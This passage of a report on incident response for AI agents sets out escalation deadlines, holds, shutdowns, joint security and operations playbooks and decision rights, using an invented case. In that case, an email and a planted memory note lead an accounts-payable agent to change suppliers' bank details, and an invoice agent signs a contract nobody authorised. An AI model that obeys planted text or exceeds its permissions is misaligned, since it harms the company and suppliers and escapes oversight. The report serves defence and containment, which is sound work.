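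| 29 minutes | How long criminals took on average in 2025 to get from the first machine they broke into to another, cited by the FBI | One security firm's reporting |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's new limit for pausing an activity if staff can't rule out a serious alert | A company rule made after one incident |
| Within an hour | The UK AI Security Institute's time from discovery to starting an investigation | One real response |
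| 60 minutes | The time within which 32% of ISACA's respondents thought they could halt an AI system | Belief |
| 72 minutes | Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025, cited by the FBI | Another firm's investigations |
| Under 3 hours | Time from first targeting to privileged access in some intrusions, cited by the FBI | Reported attacks |

The best evidence is about how fast attackers move through networks, not how fast an accounts-payable agent loses money. None of these sources shows that a particular escalation time reduced losses. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reflects its own tolerance for risk. The rule is reasonable for a company that tests AI models, but in the payment example it would allow a loss of $240,000.

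### Building an escalation ladder

A company can set its own deadlines for stopping the agent and telling senior people, based on the loss rate, how much of the harm it can undo, and how far the problem has spread. In the ladder below, "the limit" is the largest loss the company can tolerate. If conditions at more than one level apply, responders use the highest level.

| Level | When it applies | First containment | Whom to tell |
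|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can undo the harm, one agent is affected and the limit is more than a day away | Block the faulty tool | The agent owner and on-call security staff, the same day |
| 2 | The limit is less than a day away, some harm is permanent, or a second agent makes the same error | Remove write access | The heads of security and operations, within an hour |
| 3 | The limit is less than an hour away, most of the harm is permanent, or several agents share a suspect key | Hold the harmful actions at once and revoke the key | The incident commander at once, finance and legal within 15 minutes, and a senior executive within 30 |
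| 4 | The loss has passed the limit, people are in danger, or the harm has reached other organisations | Keep the hold and shut down affected agents, unless a restricted mode is safer | The chief executive within 15 minutes and the board's chair the same day |

The times for telling people are judgements, and a company should adjust them. The payment incident was Level 3 from the first wrong payment, because the limit was only 15 minutes away and the bank might not recover the money. It was Level 4 by 14:00. The clerk should have been able to trigger the hold and then call the incident commander, without first working out whether this was a security matter.

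Responders can check whether they have time to consult someone by working out how much time is left:

*time left = (tolerable loss − loss so far) ÷ hourly loss*

After two wrong payments, the company has lost $80,000. The $40,000 it has left will last five minutes. If it takes ten minutes to reach the finance director, the person on duty has to act first, so they need to be given that authority in advance.

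Senior people still need to hear early, because they may have to ask a bank to recall payments, warn suppliers or meet a legal deadline before the full investigation is finished. The first message can give the time, the amount, the action taken and the words "cause unknown". If the sender waits to find the cause, the message may arrive too late, and if they guess, executives may plan around the wrong explanation.

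### The cost of false alarms

Fast containment will sometimes stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation of 73 attack cases. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. An automatic system cut the median to 8.9 minutes but contained only 17. Two of its 16 daily containment actions affected harmless activity, such as an engineer's work during an incident.

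The automatic system missed more attacks partly because it also closed alerts that its AI model judged harmless. A company can let software impose a temporary hold but have people decide whether an alert is harmless.

*Agentic SABRE* (2026) suggests a more cautious design for ransomware. Software contains the threat automatically only if the estimated risk is high and the uncertainty is low, and otherwise passes the case to people. This suits measures that are hard to reverse. But in the payment example, the agent would keep sending $8,000 a minute while someone studied the alert, so the company should hold the payments during the review.

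Whether false alarms cost too much depends on what each one stops. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, calculates a break-even rate of false alarms, above which a stopping rule is worse than never intervening. A company can do the same calculation for payments. Suppose an alarm at 12:15 saves $840,000 in a real incident, and a false alarm shuts the agent down for an hour at a cost of $20,000. The savings from one real incident would then cover the cost of 42 false alarms.

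With one false alarm a week and one real incident a year, the automatic shutdowns would cost $1.04 million a year and save $840,000. The objection would then be right, because the company would be better off without them. If each alarm triggered only the $1,000 hold, the false alarms would cost $52,000 a year, and the hold would prevent 95% of the loss, saving about $800,000.

A shutdown can also cost much more than an hour's delay. MGM shut down its own systems during the 2023 attack, and Hossain and Calboreanu put its losses at more than $100 million. Nobody can tell from that figure how much the attack would have cost if MGM had left the systems running, but it is a good reason to try narrow measures first. The FBI likewise advises starting with narrow, reversible protections and setting a time to review each one. For some industrial and safety systems, it considers a restricted mode safer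 than a full stop.

False alarms also do harm that these sums don't include. Staff who receive too many may start to ignore them or switch the circuit breaker off. An outsider who learns what triggers the breaker could also send suspicious invoices to stop the company paying its suppliers. The attacker would gain much less from this if the hold affected only the accounts named in those invoices.

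## How can a security playbook and an operational playbook run side by side?

A company that doesn't know why its agent did damage can run both playbooks at the same time. Security staff look for an attacker while operations staff limit the business harm and restore service. Both groups report to one incident commander, write in the same log and compare findings at fixed times. Their work will sometimes conflict, so the company needs a rule for whose needs come first.

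### What goes wrong when security joins last

The usual alternative is to work in sequence, with security joining only after operations has ruled out a fault. Official guidance can encourage this. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023) covers responses triggered by events such as detected malicious activity, a discovered vulnerability or an outside alert. A run of valid payments doesn't match any of these triggers. Nelson and colleagues note that establishing that an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident often takes further analysis. When the log shows only permitted actions, that analysis may fall to finance or operations staff, who are more familiar with faults than with attacks.

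Operations staff may well find a fault. In the payment example, suppose they find that an employee uploaded a supplier spreadsheet shortly before noon. They restore yesterday's records, restart the agent and close the case. If an attacker was responsible, the restart may have deleted the logs, and the attacker can carry on, as the Triton attackers did after the plant's staff blamed a mechanical glitch. If operations instead waits for security to finish, each hour of waiting costs $20,000.

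Security practice already includes a joint approach to insider threats, a similar problem because insiders also do harm through valid permissions. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, a copy of a NIST security control, calls for coordination among business owners, human resources, procurement, operations and security staff. Incidents involving an agent with valid permissions need the same mix of people, because security staff seldom know what a normal supplier payment looks like.

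### The two-track design

The trigger for opening both tracks should depend on what the agent did, not on why. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that renews a lapsing software subscription so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A good trigger is therefore any significant payment, deletion or record change that staff can't connect to an authorised task. For a small, reversible error, someone from security can read the log the same day. Anything at Level 2 or above on the escalation ladder should open both tracks.

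| | Security track | Operational track |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did somebody steer the agent or use its key? | What did the agent damage, and how can work resume safely? |
| First tasks | Copy the agent's memory and logs, and match payment orders to its tool calls | List the affected payments, ask the banks to return them and pay urgent suppliers by hand |
| Causes to check | Planted text, false memories, stolen keys and altered tools | Faulty files, recent updates and wrong settings |
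| Needs the commander's approval to | Leave an attacker's access open in order to watch it | Restart the agent, restore a backup or delete anything |

The two tracks share a short incident record of the known facts, the possible causes and the decisions still to make. They also share a log, where everyone enters each action they take, with the time and their name. Without the log, security might mistake a colleague's repair for an intruder's work. People can correct the record as they learn more, but nobody should be able to edit old log entries.

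Google described a similar arrangement in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. One person keeps a live "source of truth" document, and another leads the response, sets priorities and keeps the teams aligned. The slides list both wrong inferences by agents and prompt injections among the new risks. They don't show that this arrangement works better than others.

The commander should schedule the checkpoints at the start, perhaps with the first after 30 minutes, the next after two hours, and longer gaps later. If each team reports only when it feels sure, the others can go days without hearing about a useful clue, as happened at OpenAI after the discovery of the agents' message board.

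A checkpoint can take ten minutes. Each track reports what it has learnt and which irreversible steps it wants to take next, and the commander decides whether the lead should change. It helps if each track writes down its estimate of the chance that an attacker is involved before hearing the other's, so that the more confident speaker doesn't settle the matter.

### What the published frameworks provide

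None of the main frameworks describes this whole design, but each supplies part of it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wrote *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for readers from engineers to executives.

| Guidance | Written for | Does it cover an unknown cause? | What a joint response can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues (NIST SP 800-61r3) | Cybersecurity leaders and staff in most organisations | Only if the event looks like a cybersecurity matter | A common vocabulary and order of work |
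| CoSAI | Technical teams, compliance staff and executives | Partly, because its early steps assume an attack | Roles, lists of evidence and staged restoration |
| OpenAI | Security leaders and technical decision-makers whose companies are introducing agents | Yes, it covers "failure or misuse" | A trigger and a severity scale that don't depend on the cause |
| NIST (ten practices) | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Not fully, because its definition excludes actions an attacker instructed | Shutdown mechanisms and checks before restarting |

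Nelson and colleagues say a separate security process has become outdated, and they want incident response integrated across the organisation. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, a separate team could handle most incidents because they were narrow and were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues no longer give step-by-step procedures, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. A company could reasonably extend their advice on integration to agentic incidents, but would have to write the operational steps itself.

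CoSAI's framework gives more practical help. Its sample table of roles makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an AI engineer carries out the shutdown and legal staff advise. The framework also lists unexpected actions by agents among its types of incident. But during triage, responders have to confirm that they have a *security* incident and sort it by type of attack, so a clerk with 24 unexplained payments would be unable to complete this step. The framework returns to operational failures as a possible cause only in the review afterwards, which it recommends holding within one to two weeks of the incident's resolution.

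OpenAI's guide fits the clerk's problem best. It counts any failure or misuse of an agent as an incident if the result was unauthorised, or plausibly could have been. It bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may be exposed, all of which responders can assess before they know the cause. Its response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. But the guide gives most of the work to security teams and doesn't explain how they should share it with operations or finance.

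The ten US practices of October 2026 cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They ask organisations to write down their intended responses to defined scenarios, build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and verify containment before letting it resume. According to Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, they are meant especially for models that a developer hasn't yet released or that have reduced safeguards. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

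NSA (2026) nevertheless urged all organisations that use such AI to adopt the practices. Its press release defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That would include a hijacked agent, which the practices' own definition excludes. A company can reasonably use the practices whether or not an attack caused the incident, but it shouldn't treat the definition as a test it has to apply during an incident.

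Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that existing frameworks such as NIST's don't deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. A company that can't tell how far the harm extends may suspend far more than it needs to. The institute proposes judging systems by how well people can observe and contain them. In the payment example, a company that could see which bank details the agent had changed could hold payments to those accounts instead of stopping every payment.

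### Do the US practices neglect victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices do address the organisation running the agent far more than the organisation the agent harms. Hugging Face, for example, was a victim of somebody else's agents and could not see their transcripts or switch them off.

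The practices partly cover victims. They include coordinating with affected parties and creating channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face if it had known whom to contact. But these measures depend on the agent's operator, and a victim may not know who that is.

NIST doesn't appear to have replied to Parnes, whose article came out on 3 December. A month earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. It covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's plans include updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. This could address part of the criticism, but it won't help a company that has an incident before the update.

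### Unified command in emergency management

Fire crews, police and medical services often work at the same disaster under different laws and different bosses. The US National Incident Management System coordinates them through unified command. The agencies' leaders agree on one set of objectives and one action plan, and normally appoint one person to direct operations. Each agency keeps authority over its own staff.

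The response to the Pentagon attack on 11 September 2001 shows how an emergency response and a criminal investigation can run side by side. Everyone soon knew it was a crime, but Arlington County's fire department commanded the site for the first ten days because people needed rescuing and the building was burning. FBI agents collected evidence at the same time. The fire department handed command to the FBI on 21 September, once the emergency work was largely over.

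A company should copy the shared plan, but it may not need unified command. Fire departments and the FBI use unified command because they have separate legal authority, so neither can simply overrule the other. A company's security and operations teams answer to the same chief executive, who can appoint one incident commander to settle disputes quickly. Unified command works better when two companies have to respond together, such as when a supplier runs the agent and the customer has lost the money.

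### How US law handles a suspected crime in an air accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States, and its investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. But under section 1131 of title 49 of the US Code, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, and notifies the NTSB.

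The law lets the FBI take priority over the NTSB without proof of a crime, and it specifies who decides. The NTSB can continue its own investigation afterward. Even before priority changes, if a federal law enforcement agency suspects a crime and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must work with the agency to preserve the evidence.

Congress added the exception in 2000, after disputes over who led such investigations. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off the New York coast in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI and the NTSB investigated side by side, with considerable friction. After 16 months, the FBI had found no evidence of a crime and ended its inquiry. The NTSB later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault. The early suspicion of an attack was wrong, which supports keeping both investigations going.

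Unlike air accident investigators, a company may have to get the damaged system running again the same day. It therefore needs to deal with urgent harm first, as the Pentagon response did, as well as follow the NTSB's rule for suspected crimes.

### A rule for changing the lead track

When the security and operational tracks conflict, the lead track takes priority. While harm continues, the whole team should put stopping it first. After that, the choice of lead track depends on how likely it is that an attacker is involved and how much harm each wrong choice would do.

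Let *q* be the chance that an attacker caused the incident. If security leads and there is no attacker, service returns later than it could have, at a cost of *D*. If operations leads and there is an attacker, the company may restart the agent too early, at a cost of *A*. On average, these mistakes cost (1 − *q*) × *D* and *q* × *A*. Security should therefore lead when *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *D*, or:

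*q > D ÷ (A + D)*

Suppose security would keep the accounts-payable agent off for an extra six hours, so *D* is $120,000. If operations restarted a hijacked agent, attentive staff might stop it after 30 minutes, so *A* is $240,000. Security should take the lead once the chance of an attacker passes one third (120 ÷ (120 + 240)).

A company that prepares a safe restricted mode can let security lead earlier. If the agent could draft payments for people to approve, the delay might cost only $5,000 an hour. *D* would fall to $30,000 and the threshold to 11%. Lost evidence also belongs in *A* and would lower the threshold further, but its value is hard to express in dollars.

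Few people will want to do this calculation during an incident, so the company should turn it into a list of signs beforehand. In the payment example, security should take the lead if any one of these signs appears: an outside message that requested the harmful change, a payment order with no matching tool call, a supplier who denies a request made in its name, or the same unfamiliar bank account appearing in two agents' work. This threshold is close to the law's "reasonably indicate" standard and far below the certainty the company would want before accusing anyone.

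The incident commander should make any change of lead, because the head of each track may have a reason to prefer one explanation. Operations wants the agent back in service, and whoever approved a careless configuration would be less embarrassed if the cause were an attack. Security should keep the lead until the team has tested an innocent explanation, or has removed the attacker's access and checked that it is gone. A lower estimate of the likelihood of an attack at one checkpoint isn't enough, since the lead could then change every two hours.

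### Restoring service against keeping evidence

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment. In the payment example, waiting for a 20-minute copy would let another $160,000 leave. Responders can avoid this loss by first blocking the payments in the payment system, which changes nothing inside the agent. They can then suspend the agent and copy it before making any further changes.

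The order matters because some containment measures destroy evidence. For a model with memory, CoSAI's suggestions include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Either could remove a planted note that nobody has copied. It is safer to leave the original agent suspended and restore service with a clean agent on another machine, using new credentials. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not invalidate an access token that another service already holds, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work in progress. Responders therefore have to stop the task and revoke its credentials before they start the replacement.

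The company can't keep everything frozen forever. If the original agent runs on equipment that the business needs, the commander can set a deadline for making the copy and release the equipment once someone has checked that the copy opens.

### Rolling back data against tracing it

A rollback returns a database to an earlier state. It would restore the suppliers' correct bank details in minutes, but could also erase the false details, the time of each change and any genuine updates staff have made since the backup. Security needs the false details to trace the money.

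Security and operations can usually both get what they need. Security exports the affected records with their full history, and operations then corrects each one with a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Until then, the hold blocks payments to the false accounts, so the bad records do little harm. If the damage is too widespread for this, operations can restore the backup to a separate system and keep the damaged database as evidence.

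A rollback can also bring the attack back. If somebody planted a false note in the agent's memory last week, yesterday's backup contains it. Operations should ask security for the earliest suspicious date before choosing a backup, and should make separate decisions about restoring the agent's memory and the supplier records.

### Open communication against alerting the attacker

The tracks need to share information freely, but an attacker who controls the agent may also see whatever it reads. If the accounts-payable agent has access to the finance mailbox, an email about the investigation could alert the attacker, who could then move the money or switch to another stolen key. The email would also enter the agent's context and could change what it does next in unpredictable ways.

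From the start, the team should therefore keep the incident record where no company agent can open it, and talk by phone or in person. An older edition of NIST's incident guide recommends encrypted communication, a "war room" for coordination and secure storage for evidence. These precautions were meant for ordinary intruders, but they also suit incidents involving agents. A company that normally uses an AI assistant to take meeting notes has to turn it off.

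Secrecy can cause problems, because suppliers need to know that their payments will be late and other staff may keep sending work to a compromised agent. The company can tell them that it is checking payment records, which is true whatever the cause. The commander should give each restriction on sharing information an end time and reconsider it at the next checkpoint. A thief will probably notice anyway once the hold has blocked a few payments, so staying silent for days achieves little.

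When an insider is suspected, the shared log is a risk, so security can keep sensitive entries in a restricted file. The main log can show only that the commander has approved a confidential step. Operations still needs to know about any restriction on its own work, even if it can't know the reason.

### The payment example over 24 hours

In this invented example, the company has prepared a hold on payments to recently changed accounts. At 14:00, the clerk triggers the hold, which stops the 25th payment, and calls the incident commander. By 14:10, security has suspended the agent and both playbooks are running.

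| Checkpoint | Security track | Operational track | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | Has copied the agent's disk and memory. All 24 payment orders match its tool calls, so a thief probably didn't send them directly | Has asked the banks to return the money. Finds that an employee uploaded a supplier spreadsheet at 11:40 | The chance of an attacker is about 20%, so operations leads. The agent stays off until someone has tested the spreadsheet |
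| 16:00 | Finds an email that the agent read at 11:50. A supposed billing service asked it to change 30 suppliers' bank details | Finds none of the new account numbers in the spreadsheet | The chance is about 67%, so security takes the lead and starts replays |
| 18:30 | Sees the agent change the details in 17 of 20 replays with the email and 1 of 20 without it | Reaches nine suppliers on old phone numbers. None has heard of the billing service | Treat the incident as an attack. Start a clean agent with an empty memory and no mailbox, which can only draft payments |
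| 22:00 | Finds a false note, planted in the old agent's memory eight days ago, that exempts the billing service from phone checks | Has used the clean agent since 19:00, with staff approving each payment. Wants to restore yesterday's memory overnight | Refuse the restoration, because that backup contains the note. Correct the supplier records with new entries |
| 08:00 | Finds the same sender in the contract agent's mailbox. That agent hasn't acted on the email | Learns that the banks have frozen $520,000 of the $960,000 | Block the sender everywhere and restrict the contract agent until security has checked its memory |
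| 14:00 | Has replaced every key the old agent could use, and finds no more planted notes | Has paid the urgent invoices and tested the clean agent | Let the clean agent pay suppliers whose details haven't changed, up to a fixed limit. A person confirms every change by phone |

A company that ran the two playbooks in sequence would probably make the wrong decision at 14:30, because the spreadsheet is a plausible explanation and nothing yet contradicts it. In the joint response, operations leads but can't close the case, and security finds the email 90 minutes later.

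By 18:30, the evidence for an attack is much stronger. The replays overlap with the email, so suppose they only double the odds of an attack, from 2:1 to 4:1. If the suppliers' denials are ten times as likely in an attack as otherwise, the odds rise to 40:1, a probability of about 98%. The commander can now treat the incident as an attack, although nobody knows who the attacker is.

At the last checkpoint, operations takes the lead again because the team has removed the attacker's access and checked the result. Security keeps looking for the thief and the missing $440,000. A senior executive should approve the restart after hearing the remaining risks. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US practices call for executives to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

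Keeping the agent off for five hours costs $100,000, and running it in restricted mode for 19 hours at $5,000 an hour costs $95,000. The total is $195,000, plus whatever the banks can't recover.

Working in sequence would have been cheaper if the spreadsheet had been the cause. Operations could have restarted the agent at 15:00. The joint response would have kept it offline until testing finished at about 16:30, which would have cost an extra $30,000. But in the attack, a restart at 15:00 could have lost another $240,000 before anyone stopped it. On these figures, the joint response is cheaper on average when the chance of an attacker is above 11% (30 ÷ 270). At 20%, it prevents an average of $48,000 in losses and adds an average of $24,000 in delay costs. The calculation leaves out the security team's time, which would raise the threshold, and the evidence that an early restart might destroy,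 which would lower it.

### Should a company have one merged playbook?

With a single playbook for every agentic incident, staff wouldn't have to choose between documents before they knew the cause, and most of the first hour's work would be the same whatever the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, uses the term "AI incident" for both intentional and unintentional failures. A template from the City of San José gives one AI incident team and one team lead responsibility for investigating malfunctions and resolving claims of harm.

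An investigation may also end without finding a single cause. Microsoft warns that training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's context can combine to cause a problem, and that investigators may only be able to narrow down the contributing factors. If both playbooks required a confirmed cause to close an incident, such a case would stay open indefinitely.

The main argument against merging the two playbooks is that one team with one list still has to decide what to check first. If it starts with faults and finds one, it may never check for an attacker, just as if it were using two playbooks one after the other. The two tracks also need different skills. Someone who can trace a stolen key may not know which suppliers will stop deliveries if they aren't paid tomorrow. A merged playbook can also become too long to use in an emergency.

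The two playbooks would probably work best with a shared beginning and separate investigations. The shared part would contain the trigger, the contacts, the first containment measures, the evidence to copy and the checkpoint times. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, recommends a single containment decision tree based on what the company can isolate without breaking production and what would happen if it did nothing. The tree would suit the shared part because responders can use it before they know the cause. After the first half-hour, each team would follow its own checklist and return to the shared record at every checkpoint.

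A company with only three responders can't staff two full teams, but it can still assign one person to look for an attacker until the next checkpoint, even if everyone else is convinced the spreadsheet was to blame. Nobody appears to have tested merged playbooks against separate ones, so a company should choose whichever its own staff can follow.

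## What do security, operations, finance, legal and the board each decide?

Each function decides the matters it knows best, and the incident commander settles disputes between them. One person on duty should be able to stop the agent alone, but restarting it should take at least two people because a mistaken restart can do far more damage than a mistaken stop. The board oversees how management handles the incident but doesn't direct the response.

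### Dividing the decisions

Published advice on AI incidents often leaves out the finance department. *Responding to AI Incidents* (Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, 2026), a set of slides for the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests roles for AI engineers, security, IT, legal, communications and the business unit concerned. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Gartner analyst Craig Porter gives similar advice and adds human resources. The Coalition for Secure AI's table of who maintains incident playbooks has columns for security, IT, developers and product managers, and makes product managers accountable for defining how severe an incident is. None of these lists includes finance, although finance staff are usually the people who can ask a bank to return money.

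The consultancy Deloitte recommends a "decision-rights map" for each significant use of AI. The map names the people who can approve the system and those who can pause it, and says whom they should consult and tell. A map for the payment example could look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments or stop the agent | The person on duty | Nobody | The incident commander at once, then the agent owner and finance |
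| Isolate systems and revoke credentials | The head of security | The agent owner, about what else depends on them | Operations and finance |
| Switch to manual work and set the order of restoration | The agent owner and the head of operations | Finance and security | Affected staff and suppliers |
| Recall payments | The finance director | Security and legal | The incident commander |
| Preserve records and notify authorities | The company's chief lawyer | Security and finance | The incident commander and the chief executive |
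| Make a public statement | The chief executive | Communications, legal and security | The board and staff |
| Restart the agent in a restricted mode | The incident commander | Security, operations and the agent owner | Finance and legal |
| Give the agent back its full permissions | A senior executive who didn't approve the agent | The incident commander, security and finance | The board's chair, after a Level 4 incident |
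| Commission an independent review | The board or one of its committees | Outside lawyers | Management |

The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, and the person on duty acts under the commander's authority.

### Security

Security decides what to isolate, which credentials to revoke and how to look for an attacker. It tells the others what the agent read, whether the payment orders match the agent's tool calls and which other agents may be at risk.

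Unless harm is continuing, security should ask what depends on a key before revoking it. Saul says response teams often can't tell which business function relied on an AI system's compromised credentials. If the accounts-payable agent shares a key with the payroll system, revoking that key could stop staff wages. Security also shouldn't decide alone to end the search for an attacker, because finance or a supplier may have the best evidence.

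### Operations and the agent owner

The agent owner and operations staff decide how to work without the agent. If three clerks can pay 60 invoices a day by hand and 200 are waiting, someone has to choose which 60 to pay first. Finance may prefer invoices with early-payment discounts, but operations knows which supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow if it isn't paid.

They also tell the investigators what the agent's task was, what normal payments look like, what changed recently and how much each hour without the agent costs. They shouldn't restart the agent or decide the cause by themselves. Deloitte recommends that each significant AI system have separate business, technical and risk owners. That way, during an incident, the manager who depends on the agent isn't the only person who can say whether it is safe.

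### Finance

Finance decides which payments to recall and contacts the banks. It also finds out who received the money and whether the company has any genuine business with them. Finance should start as soon as the hold is in place, because a thief can move the money on while the team discusses the cause.

The other functions need finance's figures to choose between containment measures. Finance should report separately how much left the company, how much the banks have frozen and how much is still missing. In the payment example, these figures were $960,000, $520,000 and $440,000 by the next morning. If one executive quotes the first figure and another quotes the third, a supplier or regulator may think the company doesn't know what it lost.

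Finance shouldn't lift the payment hold alone or record the loss as an ordinary error while the cause is unknown. The accounts-payable agent probably belongs to the finance department, so the finance director may manage the agent's owner. In that case, someone outside accounts payable, such as an internal auditor, should check the loss figure.

### Legal

The company's lawyers issue a legal hold, an order to stop deleting records that may matter in a dispute or an official inquiry. They need to name the agent's logs, memory and retrieved documents in it, because the most useful evidence could be deleted if the order covers only emails. They also decide whether the company must notify anyone, and give the incident commander the deadlines.

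Lawyers also manage privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, out of court. The rules differ between countries. In the United States, privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, and it may not cover a document the company would have produced anyway. For this reason, a US court ordered the bank Capital One in 2020 to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. It's therefore safer to keep the factual incident record separate from legal advice and assume outsiders may read the record.

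Lawyers shouldn't use privilege as a reason to keep facts from responders, and they shouldn't delay a hold while they study the law. They can help only if someone calls them, and a technology department that rarely works with lawyers may well forget to do so in the first hour. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders, just 11% called legal, compliance and risk functions critical to achieving their objectives. The question wasn't about incidents, though, and the same leaders might value lawyers more after a $960,000 loss.

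### Communications and the model provider

Communications staff draft messages to suppliers, employees and the press. They need a single source of facts, or departments may send out different versions. At Google, whoever keeps the shared incident document during a crisis also runs the main communication channels and notifies executives. Communications staff shouldn't decide what caused the incident. If the company says "we were the victim of a sophisticated attack" because it sounds better than "we don't know yet", it may have to withdraw the statement a week later.

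The model provider decides what to do with its own models, accounts and logs. It can search its records and suspend an account, but it doesn't know, for example, whether a supplier really changed banks, so it can't decide whether the customer's agent is safe to restart. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model and the machines that run it, and customers responsible for detecting incidents in their own use. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of AI developers, a developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead its response to an incident. A customer with only the general support number may take hours to reach any of them, so it should get better contacts beforehand.

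### Why one person on duty should be able to stop the agent

If the clerk spends 20 minutes looking for someone authorized to hold payments, the agent sends another $160,000. An unnecessary 20-minute hold would cost about $333.

But stopping an agent the wrong way can do serious damage. Saul has seen companies improvise containment during an incident and cause more harm than the attacker. Killing an agent mid-task can corrupt records in other systems. In the payment example, the agent might mark an invoice as paid but be stopped before it sends the money. Saul recommends that engineers and business owners agree in advance what each measure would cost the business and "who has authority to accept that cost". Measures that affect more of the business then need more senior approval, even if they are technically simple.

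In-Q-Tel recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before a company starts using it, since finding the cause of an incident can take weeks. The plan for the accounts-payable agent could include this authority:

- Any accounts-payable clerk or on-call security analyst may hold payments to recently changed accounts for up to four hours.
- If the hold fails, they may also shut the agent down for up to one hour.
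- They don't need evidence of an attack or anyone's permission, but they must call the incident commander immediately.
- The company won't punish anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

Using this authority wrongly could cost the company at most $24,000, which is four hours of the hold at $1,000 an hour plus $20,000 for the shutdown. The agent sends that much to the wrong accounts in three minutes. If stopping the agent could hurt people, the plan should name a restricted mode for the person on duty to use instead.

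Software can act on the same authority. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building systems that carry out an organisation's planned responses automatically. In its guide for companies that use agents, OpenAI would restrict automatic responses to clearly limited containment measures that people have approved beforehand. People would still judge any serious or ambiguous incident.

### Who may overrule a stop or restart the agent

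The agent owner may be the first to ask to restart the agent, since the backlog is growing and suppliers are calling. The owner should be able to argue for a restart but not order one. Only the incident commander should lift the hold, and should record the reason in the log. The chief executive can overrule the commander, but should also give a written reason. If the chief executive personally approved the agent, another executive should agree to the decision to overrule.

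Before a restart, the commander should ask every team whether it knows of a reason to keep the agent off. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, the people leading its response didn't know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules help only if the person approving the restart has heard what the other teams know.

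At least two people should approve restarting the agent, each on different grounds. Security confirms that it has removed the attacker's access, or that the team has tested an innocent explanation. The incident commander then accepts the remaining risk of running the agent in a restricted mode, and a senior executive accepts the remaining risk before the agent regains its full permissions. After a small Level 1 error, the agent owner and an on-call security analyst can decide together. OpenAI's guide tells companies to document in advance what they require before each agent resumes work, which makes it harder for a tired team to lower the standard during an incident.

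### What the board should hear and decide

The board makes its main decisions before an incident. Columnist Dave Chatterjee argues in INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) that senior executives must define which decisions agents can make unsupervised, and can't leave this to the teams that build them. He wants boards to see what agents may do as clearly as they see financial controls. Directors might ask what the accounts-payable agent can spend, what loss the company can tolerate and who can stop the agent. They need to approve the limits for agents that could cause serious harm, but don't need to approve every agent.

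During the incident, management commands the response. A director who phones the security team for updates interrupts their work, and a suggestion from a director can sound like an order. Directors should send questions through the chair to the chief executive or the incident commander.

The first message to the chair should include the amount, the action taken and the words "cause unknown". It should also state whether the harm is continuing, who is in command, when the next update will come and whether any legal deadline applies. It should name whoever approved the agent and its permissions, because directors need to know whether the person briefing them has a personal stake in what the cause turns out to be.

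Few decisions in the payment example need the board. Directors would have to act if the response went beyond management's authority, such as closing a major part of the business for a week. They would also have to decide who runs the response if the chief executive had a conflict of interest. If the incident showed that the company's limits for agents were wrong, the board should approve the new limits before the agent gets its full permissions back.

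### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide when their directors are liable for failing to oversee them. The rules come from two cases, *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* says directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that liability in either case requires bad faith, meaning a sustained failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of a known risk, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

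Courts expect more of boards when a risk is "mission critical", or central to the company's business. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to pursue claims against Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety.

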